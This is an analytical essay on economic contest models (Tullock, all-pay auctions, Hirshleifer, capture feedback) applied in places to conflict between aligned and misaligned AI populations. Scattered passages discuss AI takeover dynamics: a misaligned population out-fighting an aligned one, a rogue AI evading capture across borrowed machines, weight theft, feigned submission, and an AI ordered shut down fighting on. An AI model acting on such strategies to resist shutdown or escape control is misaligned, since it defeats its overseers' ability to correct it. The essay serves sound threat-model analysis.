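The limiting case, in which the larger effort always wins, is the all-pay auction. Everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder gets the prize. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses differences in how much parties value the prize to explain why few of them actively lobby for valuable political favours, and why they spend little relative to what is at stake. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) analyzes the auction as a model of contests such as lobbying and research races.

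If the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 50 to the weaker side, the stronger side picks an effort at random between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side stays out half the time and otherwise picks its effort the same way. If the weaker side spends 20, it wins 40% of the time, which is worth 20 to it, so it breaks even, as it would with any other amount up to 50. If the stronger side spends 20, it wins 70% of the time, because it wins the half of contests in which the weaker side stays out and 40% of the rest. This is worth 70 to it, for a net gain of 50. It could guarantee the same gain by spending 50 every time, but the weaker side would then always stay out, and the stronger side would have no reason to keep spending so much.

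The same averages hold whenever *m* is at least 2. The explanation starts with two equal sides that both value the prize at 50. Their efforts use up the prize's whole value, so both expect to gain nothing. At *m* = 2, for instance, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning 50.

Now suppose one side values the prize at 100, while the other still values it at 50 and stays out half the time. The stronger side spends as before, so the weaker side still expects to gain nothing. The stronger side wins 100 unopposed half the time, which adds 50 to its expected gain whatever it spends. Its spending affects the outcome half as often, but the prize is worth twice as much to it, so its best levels of spending are unchanged. In general, the weaker side competes with probability *v* and wins with probability *v*/2, where *v* is its valuation divided by the stronger side's.

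In *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, Sahm (2022) credits José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm (2010) with showing that an equilibrium equivalent to the all-pay auction exists at every *m* of 2 or more, and that above 2 every equilibrium is of this kind. In *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, Ewerhart (2024) proves that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomized strategies. Only the pattern of efforts changes with *m*. Ewerhart's 2015 paper shows that when the sides are equal and *m* is finite and above 2, contestants choose from infinitely many separate effort levels, which get closer together near zero. They avoid the amounts in between because a "halfhearted" effort returns less than the contestant puts in.

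### What the weaker side loses

| *m* | Weaker side competes | Its chance of winning | Average efforts, stronger and weaker | Expected gains, stronger and weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always | 41% | 12.1 and 6.1 | 46.4 and 14.6 |
| 1 | always | 33% | 22.2 and 11.1 | 44.4 and 5.6 |
| 1.38 | always | 28% | 27.7 and 13.9 | 44.6 and 0 |
| 1.6 | 69% of the time | 26% | 25.8 and 12.9 | 48.4 and 0 |
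| 2 and above | 50% of the time | 25% | 25 and 12.5 | 50 and 0 |

The table shows the case *v* = 1/2, with a prize worth 100 to the stronger side and 50 to the weaker. Between *m* = 1 and *m* = 2, the weaker side's chance of winning falls by only eight percentage points, to a quarter, but its expected gain falls to zero. The gain has already reached zero at the threshold.

Raising decisiveness above 2 does not help the stronger side. According to Sahm, someone who sets a contest's decisiveness, for example by choosing the size of a jury, and wants the stronger side to win does equally well with any value of 2 or more. At those values the stronger side's odds of winning are (2 − *v*)/*v*, which is always less than twice the ratio of valuations. The ratio form alone gives odds of 16 to 1 for a two-to-one lead in effort at *m* = 4, but the equilibrium odds between sides with valuations of 100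 and 50 never exceed 3 to 1. The weaker side avoids the contests it would be most likely to lose and makes a serious effort when it competes.

Much of that protection comes from secrecy. If the larger effort always wins and the stronger side can see its rival's effort before choosing its own, the stronger side will spend slightly more. The weaker side would never gain from spending over 50, so it could never win and would stay out for good. An AI population that could monitor its rival's preparations closely enough might therefore make the rival withdraw completely, which cannot happen in the model with simultaneous choices.

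Total spending peaks at 41.6 at the threshold, compared with 37.5 when *m* is 2 or more. As in the shared-income model, a fall in fighting can mean that one side has partly given up.

The weaker side keeps all its resources when it stays out and breaks even on average when it competes. A single contest can still do serious damage. At the threshold, the weaker side spends 13.9 and gets nothing back 72% of the time. If its reserves were only slightly above its viability minimum, it could fail after one such loss, even though the model, which is based only on averages, shows no average loss from competing.

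### Fewer resources are different from a lower valuation

So far we have assumed no limit on the resources either side can use. In a conflict between AI populations, the weaker side may want the prize just as much as the stronger side but have less computing power to use. Having less computing power has no effect until decisiveness is high enough, and then it can hurt the weaker side more than valuing the prize less would.

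Suppose both sides value the prize at 100, but one can spend at most 50. Up to *m* = 2, each side's equilibrium effort is *m* times a quarter of the prize, or 25 at *m* = 1 and 50 at *m* = 2. The poorer side can spend that much, so its chance of winning stays at 50%. Its spending limit begins to matter above *m* = 2.

In the all-pay auction, the richer side can guarantee victory by spending just over 50. The poorer side then competes half the time, as it would if it valued the prize at 50 and had no spending limit. But its chance of winning is 12.5% instead of the 25% it would have in that case, because the richer side now spends the winning amount half the time. The value *v* therefore cannot simply be replaced by the inverse of the resource ratio. How much a shortage of resources matters depends on whether the prize is large enough to make the poorer side reach its limit.

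### Contests with more than two sides

The results for two sides do not all carry over to contests with more. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, found that when returns to effort are increasing, a contest may have several equilibria in fixed efforts or none. This is largely because each active contestant must have at least a (*m* − 1)/*m* chance of winning. At *m* = 1.6 that minimum is 37.5%, so no more than two contestants can be active in such an equilibrium. With three identical AI populations, two can compete while the third stays out. Any of the three could be the one left out, and the model does not determine which, so a population can be excluded even though it is no weaker than the others.

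With many contestants, it can be very hard to work out whether an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists. In a model by He and colleagues, each contestant has its own decisiveness parameter, and the difficulty comes from those with values between 1 and 2, each of which might compete or stay out. When there are only a few of these, a computer can find the answer quickly. When there are many, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They had cryptocurrency mining in mind, where thousands of unequal competitors use computing power to race for a fixed reward. A conflict among many separate AI systems could have the same structure, and it might not settle into any stable set of participants.

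Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, derives Tullock's formula from a model of a tournament and concludes that the least effort a contestant can make should be one unit rather than zero. This minimum guarantees that the basic model has an equilibrium, and it means that a side making the least effort still has a small chance of winning. Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, study two sides who fight on several fronts and find that only the side with strictly higher costs ever stays out.

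### When the leader's effort strengthens the follower

The weaker side's withdrawal also depends on a property of the ratio form that is easy to overlook. Whenever one side is ahead in effort, each further unit it spends makes its rival's next unit less effective. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression and show that it holds in Tullock's contest at every *m*. They propose a formula in which the effect can go either way:

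$$p_1 = \tfrac12 + (C_1 - C_2)\big(c - b(C_1 + C_2) + a\,C_1C_2\big)$$

The constants *b* and *c* are positive, and *a* can have either sign. If side 2 is spending nothing, its first unit of effort raises its chance of winning at a rate of *c* − *aC*₁². More spending by the leader therefore makes entry less attractive when *a* is positive and more attractive when *a* is negative. Sorokin and Matros call the second case empowerment.

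The main example is a patent race. When patents are strong, a leading firm's research closes off options for the firm behind it, but when knowledge leaks out through imitation and staff changing jobs, the same research makes the follower's work more productive. An AI population that could copy its rival's published methods or steal its model weights would benefit from the rival's research in the same way, so the rival could not drive it out just by investing more.

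The formula can produce probabilities below zero or above one, so Sorokin and Matros cap it at zero and one. In the case where both sides know each other's costs, Sorokin and Matros also assume that those costs are equal, so the model has no direct counterpart to the threshold 1 + *v*ᵐ. Still, it shows that a stronger side's spending need not discourage a weaker one, and that this discouragement is built into the ratio form.

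### A side that faces destruction

In Tullock's model, the weaker side withdraws because doing so is safe. If defeat means destruction, withdrawing is no longer safe, which changes the weaker side's decision about whether to compete.

How hard a side fights depends on the difference in value between winning and losing. Suppose the prize is worth 50 to the weaker side, but if it loses, with or without a fight, it also loses something else it values at 50. It now has 100 at stake, the same as its rival, so *v* rises from 1/2 to 1 and it always competes up to *m* = 2. If losing would instead destroy it, and it values its survival at 150, it has 200 at stake, twice as much as its rival. At *m* = 2 and above, it would then always compete, while the side that was originally stronger would stay out half the time. This assumes the threatened side has the resources to act on its higher stakes.

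If the winner takes everything, destruction also makes unspent resources worthless to the loser. Let *W* be what the weaker side will hold if it wins, before subtracting its effort *C*₂. Its expected gain is *p*₂(*W* − *C*₂), which is zero if it spends nothing and positive for any effort between zero and *W*. It therefore never withdraws, however decisive the contest is. When its chances are poor, its best effort is close to *m*/(*m* + 1) of *W*, or two thirds at *m* = 2. If that is more than it has, it spends everything, as the poorer side does in the all-in corner of the shared-income model.

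In the AI Futures scenario, Agent-4 gains nothing by holding back once the government has ordered it shut down. An aligned minority facing permanent loss of control would be in the same position. So would an AI system that would survive defeat but lose any chance of achieving its goals.

A threat works differently if it applies only to a side that resists. With valuations of 100 and 50 at *m* = 1, the weaker side expects to gain 5.6. A penalty of 8 for fighting and losing, with none for staying out, would make its expected gain from competing slightly negative, so it would no longer be certain to compete even at this low decisiveness. A stronger side that wants its rival to withdraw therefore does better to threaten only resistance, but the threat will work only if the rival believes it will be left alone once it stops fighting.

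## Contests decided by the difference in forces: submission and insurgency

In Hirshleifer's alternative to the ratio form, the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, so a side can surrender without losing everything. A much weaker side gives up completely, while a somewhat stronger one usually stays quiet but occasionally attacks with more force than its rival has deployed.

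### The logistic form

The formula is a logistic curve, with a sensitivity *k* in place of the exponent *m*:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}} \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad \frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{k(C_1-C_2)}$$

At *k* = 0.04, a lead of 10 units gives a 60% chance of winning and a lead of 50 gives 88%. A side with no forces still has a 12% chance, or a 12% share, against an opponent with 50 units.

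Hirshleifer preferred this curve for many conflicts for two reasons. First, he thought the ratio form suited idealized battles, fought on uniform ground with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. In most real conflicts the losing side has places to hide, and the winner has incomplete information and gets tired or distracted. Second, he thought an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. On the logistic curve an extra unit of effort raises a side's chance by *k* *p*₁*p*₂, which is highest when the two sides are even. In the ratio form, returns to effort always start to fall before a side has caught up. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's curves for combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, on which returns peaked close to equality. Dupuy attributed the small difference from equality to the greater effectiveness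 of German units.

The formula does not give the loser a refuge in the strict sense. An unarmed side's 12% falls to about 2% if the opponent has 100 units and to 0.03% if it has 200. The loser keeps something only because the winner would have to give up more to take the rest than it would gain.

### Why the weaker side gives up

As in the previous section, *V* is what the prize is worth to a side, and each unit of effort costs 1. An extra unit brings in *k* *p*₁*p*₂*V*. Since *p*₁*p*₂ can never exceed one quarter, effort never pays for a side whose valuation is at or below

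$$V = \frac{4}{k}$$

This threshold is 100 when *k* = 0.04. If neither side values the prize at more than 100, neither side arms and each gets half. This peaceful outcome is impossible under the ratio form.

In Hirshleifer's main example the valuations are 400 and 100. The weaker side is exactly at the threshold and spends nothing. The stronger side adds forces until another unit would no longer raise its expected net gain, which happens when *p*₁*p*₂ = 1/16. That requires an effort of 65.8 and gives the stronger side a 93.3% chance of winning and the weaker side 6.7%. Their expected net gains are 307.4 and 6.7. With the same valuations in the ratio form at *m* = 1, the weaker side would spend 16, win 20% of the time and have an expected net gain of only 4. It therefore gains more in the difference form, where it doesn't fight, even though it wins a third as often.

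A side that values the prize at somewhat more than 4/*k* may still submit. When it is far behind, a small effort gains it little, so its alternative to submitting is to overtake its rival. Suppose the weaker side values the prize at 130 and faces a force of 65.8. Its best attack would use 92 units and win 74% of the time, for an expected net gain of 4.2, compared with 8.7 from doing nothing. Attacking is better only if it values the prize at more than about 137.

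The more the stronger side values the prize, the smaller the share it leaves the loser. The part it leaves is worth 1/(*k* *p*₁) to the stronger side, or roughly 25 in these examples, regardless of the prize's total value. If the stronger side valued the prize at 4,000 instead of 400, the loser would keep about 0.6%. Surrender to an AI population that places a very high value on every remaining unit of computing power would therefore leave the loser almost nothing, quite possibly less than its viability minimum.

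When the two sides value winning differently, they also cannot both settle on fixed, positive efforts. One more unit of effort changes the odds equally for both, but side 1 wants to stop when *k* *p*₁*p*₂ equals 1/*V*₁ and side 2 when it equals 1/*V*₂. At least one side must therefore exert no effort or randomize. Hirshleifer notes that this result assumes a constant cost per unit of effort, and that two unequal sides might both fight steadily if the cost per unit rises with effort.

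A contest can depend on the difference between two sides without leading the weaker one to submit. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2015), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, study rivals who gather evidence to persuade an audience such as a court or an electorate. In their simplest version, a side's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' probabilities of finding good evidence, and each unit of effort adds less than the one before. Each side's best level of effort then doesn't depend on its rival's effort, so a weak side doesn't try less hard against a strong rival. In the logistic form, by contrast, the weaker side gives up because its first units of effort achieve so little.

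### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Hirshleifer left open what happens when neither peace nor submission is an equilibrium. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) proved that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms. Peace requires both sides to value the prize at 4/*k* or less. If only the stronger side values it well above that level, the weaker side submits. The table gives the boundaries that follow from Ewerhart's equations when *k* = 0.04 and the stronger side values the prize at 400.

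| Outcome | Stronger side | Weaker side | Weaker side's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | fixed force | no force | up to 137 |
| Insurgency | fixed force | usually none, sometimes a large attack | 137 to 153 |
| War | randomizes | randomizes | above 153 |

Insurgency matters most when one side seems to have won. Suppose the weaker side values the prize at 150. The stronger side then keeps a force of 79 instead of 66. The weaker side does nothing about 81% of the time. The other 19% of the time, it attacks with 112 units, a larger force than its rival's, and wins 79% of those attacks. In the semi-mixed equilibrium of the ratio form, by contrast, the weaker side's effort is always smaller than its rival's.

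If the weaker side never attacked, the stronger side would cut its force to 66, which would make an attack worthwhile. The stronger side would arm more heavily if attacks came too often, and attacking would then bring a net loss. The stronger side's net gain is 249, compared with 307 when its rival submits. The weaker side's net gain is 6.0, slightly less than the 6.7 it received when the prize was worth only 100 to it.

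Raising the stronger side's valuation of the prize makes attacks less frequent but not smaller. If that side valued the prize at 600, it would still keep 79 units and attacks would still use 112, but they would happen only about 2% of the time. Attacks stop completely once its valuation reaches about 650. Raising the weaker side's valuation makes attacks larger and more frequent.

A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a beaten AI population has submitted. If the population has a 19% chance of attacking in each of five independent contests, the chance that it never attacks is 35%. The same calculation applies to a misaligned population watching an aligned minority it believes it has subdued.

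In the example, insurgency turns into war when the weaker side's valuation passes 153. At that point the stronger side does equally well with a force of about 82 or about 112, and above that valuation it starts to vary its own effort. Ewerhart describes this as a challenge to the stronger side's moderation. In other cases the stronger side instead starts to withdraw occasionally, as when a police force accepts that it cannot always control certain rural areas.

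The insurgency result depends on how luck is distributed. Ewerhart's proof covers logistic and normal distributions, among others. If all amounts of luck within fixed limits are equally likely, insurgency occurs only when the weaker side's valuation has one exact value. The result does not require sophisticated players. If each side simply responds to the average of the other's past behaviour, both eventually use each level of effort as often as the equilibrium predicts.

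### Better weapons, lower costs and more noise

Having better weapons or lower costs is like valuing the prize more. A side whose forces are twice as effective, or cost half as much, behaves as if the prize were worth twice as much to it.

Suppose two sides are at peace, each values the prize at 100, and *k* = 0.04. If side 1's weapons become four times as effective, it behaves like the side that values the prize at 400 in Hirshleifer's example. It spends about 16, and its net gain rises from 50 to 77. Side 2 submits, and its gain drops from 50 to 6.7. Neither side's goals have changed, but conquest now takes few enough resources to be worthwhile. If both sides' weapons had improved by the same factor, the result would have been war, so a balance of power does not by itself keep the peace in this model.

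Lower costs for the weaker side can end its submission. With valuations of 400 and 100, cutting its costs by a third leads to insurgency, and cutting them by half leads to war. Ewerhart suggests the North American fur trade as a possible historical example, since it made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century. A large enough technological advance by one side can also end a war by making the other submit, and Ewerhart mentions the atomic bomb as an example. These cases only illustrate the model. Ewerhart found it much harder to think of a conflict that ended peacefully because weapons improved.

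More noise means a lower *k*, which has the same effect as reducing both valuations by the same proportion. With valuations fixed at 400 and 100, the outcome changes as follows:

| *k* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| up to 0.01 | peace |
| 0.01 to 0.059 | submission |
| 0.059 to 0.067 | insurgency |
| above 0.067 | war |

Once the weaker side has submitted, making the conflict more decisive eventually leads it to fight again. The share it can keep without fighting shrinks from 6.7% at *k* = 0.04 to 4.4% at 0.059. Overtaking the rival also becomes more attractive, because a smaller lead is enough to win. Ewerhart shows that as *k* grows without limit, the expected gains approach those of the all-pay auction, which are 300 and 0 here. In that auction, the weaker side fights a quarter of the time and wins one contest in eight, more often than when it submits at *k* = 0.04.

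When there are more than two sides, high decisiveness can keep some of them out of the contest. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) proves that, once *k* is high enough, each contestant either never fights or sometimes spends nearly as much as the second-highest valuation of the prize. Contestants with valuations below the second-highest never fight. One of three identical contestants may also stay out, as in the ratio form.

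### The effect of scale

Multiplying both forces by ten leaves the odds unchanged in the ratio form, but in the logistic form it can turn a close contest into a near-certain victory. At *k* = 0.04, a force of 30 beats a force of 20 about 60% of the time, while 300 beats 200 about 98% of the time. To reproduce these chances, the ratio form would need *m* to be about 1 in the first case and about 10 in the second. If the logistic form correctly describes a conflict between AI populations, growth alone could make the conflict decisive. Both sides could grow tenfold and keep the same shares of computing power, and the smaller one would still lose most of its chance of winning.

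Many economists regard this dependence on scale as a defect. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) quotes an objection that Hirshleifer himself raised in 2000. The formula gives the same odds to 1,000 soldiers against 999 as to 3 against 2, although the smaller side should surely have a better chance in the first case. The serious question is whether a real increase in the size of both forces should change the odds, since a change of units, such as counting battalions instead of soldiers, only requires adjusting *k*.

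Whether the difference or the ratio of forces determines each side's chance of winning depends on how luck grows with the forces. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain that the logistic form follows if each side's performance is its military capacity plus a random amount, and the ratio form if it is capacity multiplied by a random factor, given suitable distributions in each case. Luck matters less as armies grow if the random amount stays the same size, but if luck grows in proportion to the armies, only their ratio matters.

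Several formulas keep the idea of a difference but remove the dependence on scale. One divides the difference in efforts by their total. A simple version is

$$p_1 = \frac12 + b\,\frac{C_1-C_2}{C_1+C_2}$$

with *b* between zero and one half. At *b* = 0.4, an unarmed side keeps 10% whatever its opponent spends, which is a true refuge. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages derive another version, based on the difference between the logarithms of the efforts. It is also independent of scale, but a side that spends nothing against an armed opponent again loses everything.

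These formulas rule out submission. Because only relative size matters, a tiny force does as well as a large one against an unarmed opponent. If the weaker side submitted, the stronger side would therefore cut its force to almost nothing, and the weaker side would start fighting again. Beviá and Corchón's *Relative difference contest success function* (2015) finds that both sides fight whenever an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists. With valuations of 400 and 100 and *b* = 0.4, the efforts are 51.2 and 12.8, and the weaker side wins 26% of the time. Its net gain is 13.2, compared with 10 if it spent nothing against the same force. Ewerhart also proves that no smooth formula that treats both sides alike and ignores scale can have returns to effort that peak exactly when the two forces are equal.

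Battle records have not settled whether the ratio form or the difference form is right. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the main data set on individual battles cannot be used to estimate the logistic version of the difference form, because most of its battles are from the Second World War, and for those it gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power. They report that Hwang (2009) found the ratio form a better fit for seventeenth-century European battles. Jia found that a difference form with normally distributed noise fit basketball data best.

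## Capture that feeds the next round: extinction when decisiveness exceeds one

In the models so far, fighting decides who gets a prize or a share of income, and the loser's resource base is not at stake. But sides often fight over the resources they fight with, such as land or computing power. Each victory then makes the next one easier, which is called capture feedback. Hirshleifer built it into the model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. If neither side changes how hard it fights, both can survive when decisiveness is below 1, but one of them shrinks towards nothing when decisiveness is above 1. The threshold is higher if the stronger side eases off, or if both sides receive new resources from elsewhere. A side that needs a minimum income to survive can be eliminated when decisiveness is well below the threshold.

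### The 1995 model

Hirshleifer uses "anarchy" to mean any situation in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He distinguishes anarchy from chaos because such relationships can settle into a stable pattern.

In the model, two sides divide a fixed resource base. Each puts a fraction *f* of what it holds into fighting, called its fighting intensity, and the rest into production. The fighting then decides how the whole base is divided. Side 1's effort is *f*₁ times its resources, so under the ratio form the resource ratio *r* changes from one round to the next as follows:

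$$r_{t+1} = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\,r_t\right)^m$$

In a steady state the ratio stays the same from round to round. Setting both sides of the equation equal to *r* and solving gives

$$r^* = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right)^{m/(1-m)}$$

Below *m* = 1, the long-run ratio of resources depends only on the two sides' intensities, not on their starting resources. At *m* = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a side that fights twice as intensively as its rival ends up with twice the resources. With the same difference in intensity, the ratio is 16 to 1 at *m* = 0.8, where the exponent is 4, and 512 to 1 at *m* = 0.9. The weaker side can therefore become negligible before decisiveness reaches 1.

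Whether the two sides reach this steady state depends on *m*. Each round multiplies the logarithm of *r*/*r*\* by *m*, so the gap between *r* and *r*\* closes when *m* is below 1 and widens when it is above 1. The table starts with a lead of 1.2 to 1 and assumes equal intensities, so the steady state is equality.

| After round | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
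| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 2.52 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 1.003 | 1.20 | 8.0 | about 117,000 |

At *m* = 1.5 the lead looks modest for several rounds, then reaches 8 to 1 after six rounds and about 37,000 to 1 after ten. The weaker side may have only a few rounds left by the time it is obviously losing.

### A tipping point above one

The side that starts with more resources can still be eliminated. Above *m* = 1, the steady state becomes a tipping point, and the side that fights less intensively survives only if its initial lead is large enough to put it past that point. If the poorer side fights twice as intensively, the richer side needs a lead of more than 8 to 1 to survive at *m* = 1.5, 4 to 1 at *m* = 2 and about 2.5 to 1 at *m* = 4.

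Suppose an aligned population has five times the computing power of a misaligned one, but keeps half of it on civilian work while its rival puts everything into the fight. At *m* = 1.5, the ratio falls from 5 to about 4.0, 2.8 and 1.6 over the first three rounds. The misaligned population is ahead after the fourth round and has 26 times as much computing power after the sixth. If the aligned population had started with a lead of 10 to 1, it would have won even with half its computing power on civilian work. It could also win from 5 to 1 by committing more of its computing power to the fight soon enough. High decisiveness favours the side with more resources only if that side commits enough of them early.

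### When the stronger side eases off

These results hold the intensities fixed, although a side that already holds nearly everything has little left to capture. Suppose instead that in each round both sides choose the intensity that gives them the most income in that round, where income is the part of their newly divided resources that they do not spend on fighting. Each side then raises its intensity until

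$$\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} = m\,p_2, \qquad \frac{f_2}{1-f_2} = m\,p_1$$

The side with fewer resources puts a larger fraction of them into fighting, as in the paradox of power, so a small lead now grows only when *m* is above 2, rather than above 1. At *m* = 1.5, a lead of 1.2 to 1 shrinks to 1.16 to 1 after one round and keeps shrinking. Even when *m* is above 2, the weaker side never disappears, because the stronger side reduces its fighting effort before eliminating it. At *m* = 3, the ratio settles at about 52 to 1, with the richer side putting 5% of its resources into fighting and the poorer side 75%.

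But the richer side holds back like this only if it is short-sighted. If it doubled the 5% it spends on fighting for two rounds, its lead would grow to more than 6,000 to 1, even if the poorer side put everything into fighting. The richer side would give up about another twentieth of its income in each of those rounds and would hardly need to fight again. A side that expected to last for many rounds, as an AI population might, would have good reason to do this.

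Economists have also criticized the 1995 model for treating the contestants as short-sighted. In *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010) describe it as a one-shot game repeated by players who maximize only their current payoff. They quote an objection by John Maxwell and Rafael Reuveny that Hirshleifer gave no equations for how the variables change over time. The recursion above supplies such an equation for the resource ratio, but not for the intensities.

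Patience can make contenders fight more or less, depending mainly on whether losing leaves them with less to fight with next time. Eggert and colleagues recount a two-period model by Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos in which a larger payoff in the first period brings more resources in the second, so patient contenders fight harder at the start to capture more of the income. In Eggert and colleagues' own model, each contender's own resources are fixed and safe from capture. The contenders fight over a shared stock that they also build up together, such as cultivated land, and patient contenders fight less because fighting leaves less effort for building.

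### Smaller stakes and outside supply

Few conflicts put everything at stake in every round. The next two calculations extend Hirshleifer's model but are not his, and both assume equal intensities.

Suppose the two sides fight over only a fraction *c* of all resources in each round and keep the rest. If *s* is side 1's share, and *p*(*s*) is the share of the contested part that it wins, then

$$s_{t+1} = (1-c)\,s_t + c\,p(s_t)$$

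When the sides are nearly equal, each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 + *c*(*m* − 1). This factor exceeds 1 whenever *m* does, so a smaller *c* slows the gap's growth but leaves the threshold for *m* at 1. At *m* = 1.5 with a fifth of resources contested per round, a lead of 1.2 to 1 grows to only 1.38 to 1 after six rounds and takes 28 rounds to pass 8 to 1. The weaker side cannot lose more than a fifth of its resources in one round. Limiting the stakes doesn't prevent its eventual elimination, but does give it time to find help or negotiate.

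An outside supply does move the threshold. Suppose a fraction *e* of all resources wears out each round, and new resources replace it, with half going to each side. The two sides still fight over a fraction *c*, and whatever remains stays where it was:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-e-c)\,s_t + c\,p(s_t) + \frac{e}{2}$$

Each round now multiplies a small gap by 1 − *e* + *c*(*m* − 1), so the gap grows only if

$$m > 1 + \frac{e}{c}$$

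The threshold is 1.25 when 5% of resources are replaced and 20% are contested per round, and 2 when 10% are replaced and 10% are contested. The equal supply narrows the gap between the sides every round, so the gap grows only if the contest widens it faster.

The supply also prevents the weaker side from being eliminated above the threshold. In the first of these examples, at *m* = 1.5, the ratio settles at about 5 to 1 and the weaker side keeps 16% of all resources. Even at very high decisiveness it keeps at least 10%, because its share cannot stay below *e*/(2(*e* + *c*)).

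This result depends on both sides receiving the same supply of new resources. If each side instead received new resources in proportion to what it already held, they would not narrow the gap, and the threshold would return to 1. Selling chips to the highest bidder would probably have this effect, while guaranteeing both populations the same number of chips would raise the threshold. Such a guarantee would protect a misaligned minority as well as an aligned one.

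### Dying below the threshold

In the 1995 model, a side's income can fall below its viability minimum even when the resource ratio is stable, because fighting uses up a growing share of every side's resources as *m* approaches 1.

Suppose *N* equal sides share a base of *R*, income is whatever a side does not spend on fighting, and each chooses the intensity that gives it the highest steady-state income. Raising intensity by 1% eventually raises a side's share by *m*/(1 − *m*) times its rivals' combined share, in percent. Balancing this gain against the lost production gives

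$$f = \frac{m(N-1)}{N-m}, \qquad I = \frac{R(1-m)}{N-m}$$

The table shows the results for a base of 100. The last column gives the largest number of sides that can each earn a viability minimum of 10.

| *m* | Share of resources spent on fighting, two sides | Income of each | Sides that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 42.9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 | 1 |

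Without fighting, each side would earn 50. At *m* = 0.9, neither can earn the 10 it needs, even though neither is ahead. The side that holds out longer gets the whole base, and the model does not determine which side that is.

When one side has better technology, it is clearer which side dies. At *m* = 0.8, two equal sides would each earn 16.7. If one side's forces become twice as effective, its rival raises the share of its resources devoted to fighting to 75%, while the better-equipped side devotes only 50%. The rival's harder fighting keeps the resource ratio at about 3 to 1, far below the 16 to 1 that equal intensities would produce. The rival still holds a quarter of all resources, but it fights so much that its income is only 6, while the better-equipped side earns 38. If the minimum viable income is 10, the rival dies.

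An AI population would also have a viability minimum, since it must pay for power and replace failing hardware. A population that can store its weights and restart later may need almost no income to avoid permanent extinction. A population that has to keep serving customers or maintaining its own data centres would need more.

### Amorphy and hierarchy

Hirshleifer describes two ways anarchy can break down. One is hierarchy, in which a more organized system replaces the rivalry between independent contenders. High decisiveness tends to lead to hierarchy, because the side that captures the whole base can set the rules for everyone else.

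The alternative is "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources for long enough to defend them. Hirshleifer's example is fish in the open sea, whose food moves around too much for a territory to be worth defending. The fish compete by eating the food before others do, which biologists call scramble competition, as distinct from competition in which animals keep each other away from food.

A rogue AI population that moved between borrowed machines and abandoned each one when discovered would be closer to amorphy than to anarchy. A stronger rival could not defeat it by capturing its resource base, because it would have none, so the threshold at *m* = 1 would not describe its chances of survival. It would also struggle to build up resources of its own.

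### When each side consists of individuals

The threshold of 1 applies when each side acts as a unit. Coexistence can be stable at higher decisiveness when the members of each group decide individually how much to fight. Hausken finds that this holds even when each member has a strict minimum income.

The main reason is the collective action problem. A member who fights bears the whole burden but shares the gains with the rest of the group, so members leave the fighting to one another. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken) presents a related model in which members also fight over how to divide what the group has. This infighting uses effort that could have gone into fighting the rival group.

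Free riding could raise the threshold, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that doubling a group's resources increases its fighting effort by only 41%, because a larger group has more free riders. Effort then grows with the square root of resources, and each round multiplies the logarithm of the resource ratio by *m*/2 instead of *m*. A lead grows only when *m* is above 2, rather than 1. Hausken's model is more detailed, and he finds no abrupt breakdown. The balance gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness or the cost of fighting rises, as groups differ more in fighting efficiency, or as their sizes become more equal. Higher decisiveness also reduces the number of groups that can coexist, while a higher cost of fighting increases it.

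How far this applies to AI systems depends on how united each population is. Thousands of copies of one model with the same goals might have almost no collective action problem, which would restore Hirshleifer's threshold. A coalition of companies, governments and several different aligned models would probably have a serious one. If only the coalition had the problem, free riding would make it fight less intensely without restraining its opponent, so above *m* = 1 it would need a larger lead to stay safe.

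### Wars for everything

Hirshleifer and Hausken treat the outcome of fighting as a division of resources. In *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017), the winner of a war takes everything the loser has. Rulers control kingdoms connected in a network, and each ruler can attack neighbours with all their resources. Any war eliminates the loser, whatever the value of the decisiveness parameter *m*, so decisiveness determines who wants to fight.

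The threshold is again 1. If two rulers have 60 and 40 units, the richer one wins 60% of the time at *m* = 1, so on average it still has 60 units after the war. At *m* = 2 it wins 69% of the time and gains on average. At *m* = 0.5 it wins 55% of the time and loses on average, so only the poorer ruler has a reason to attack.

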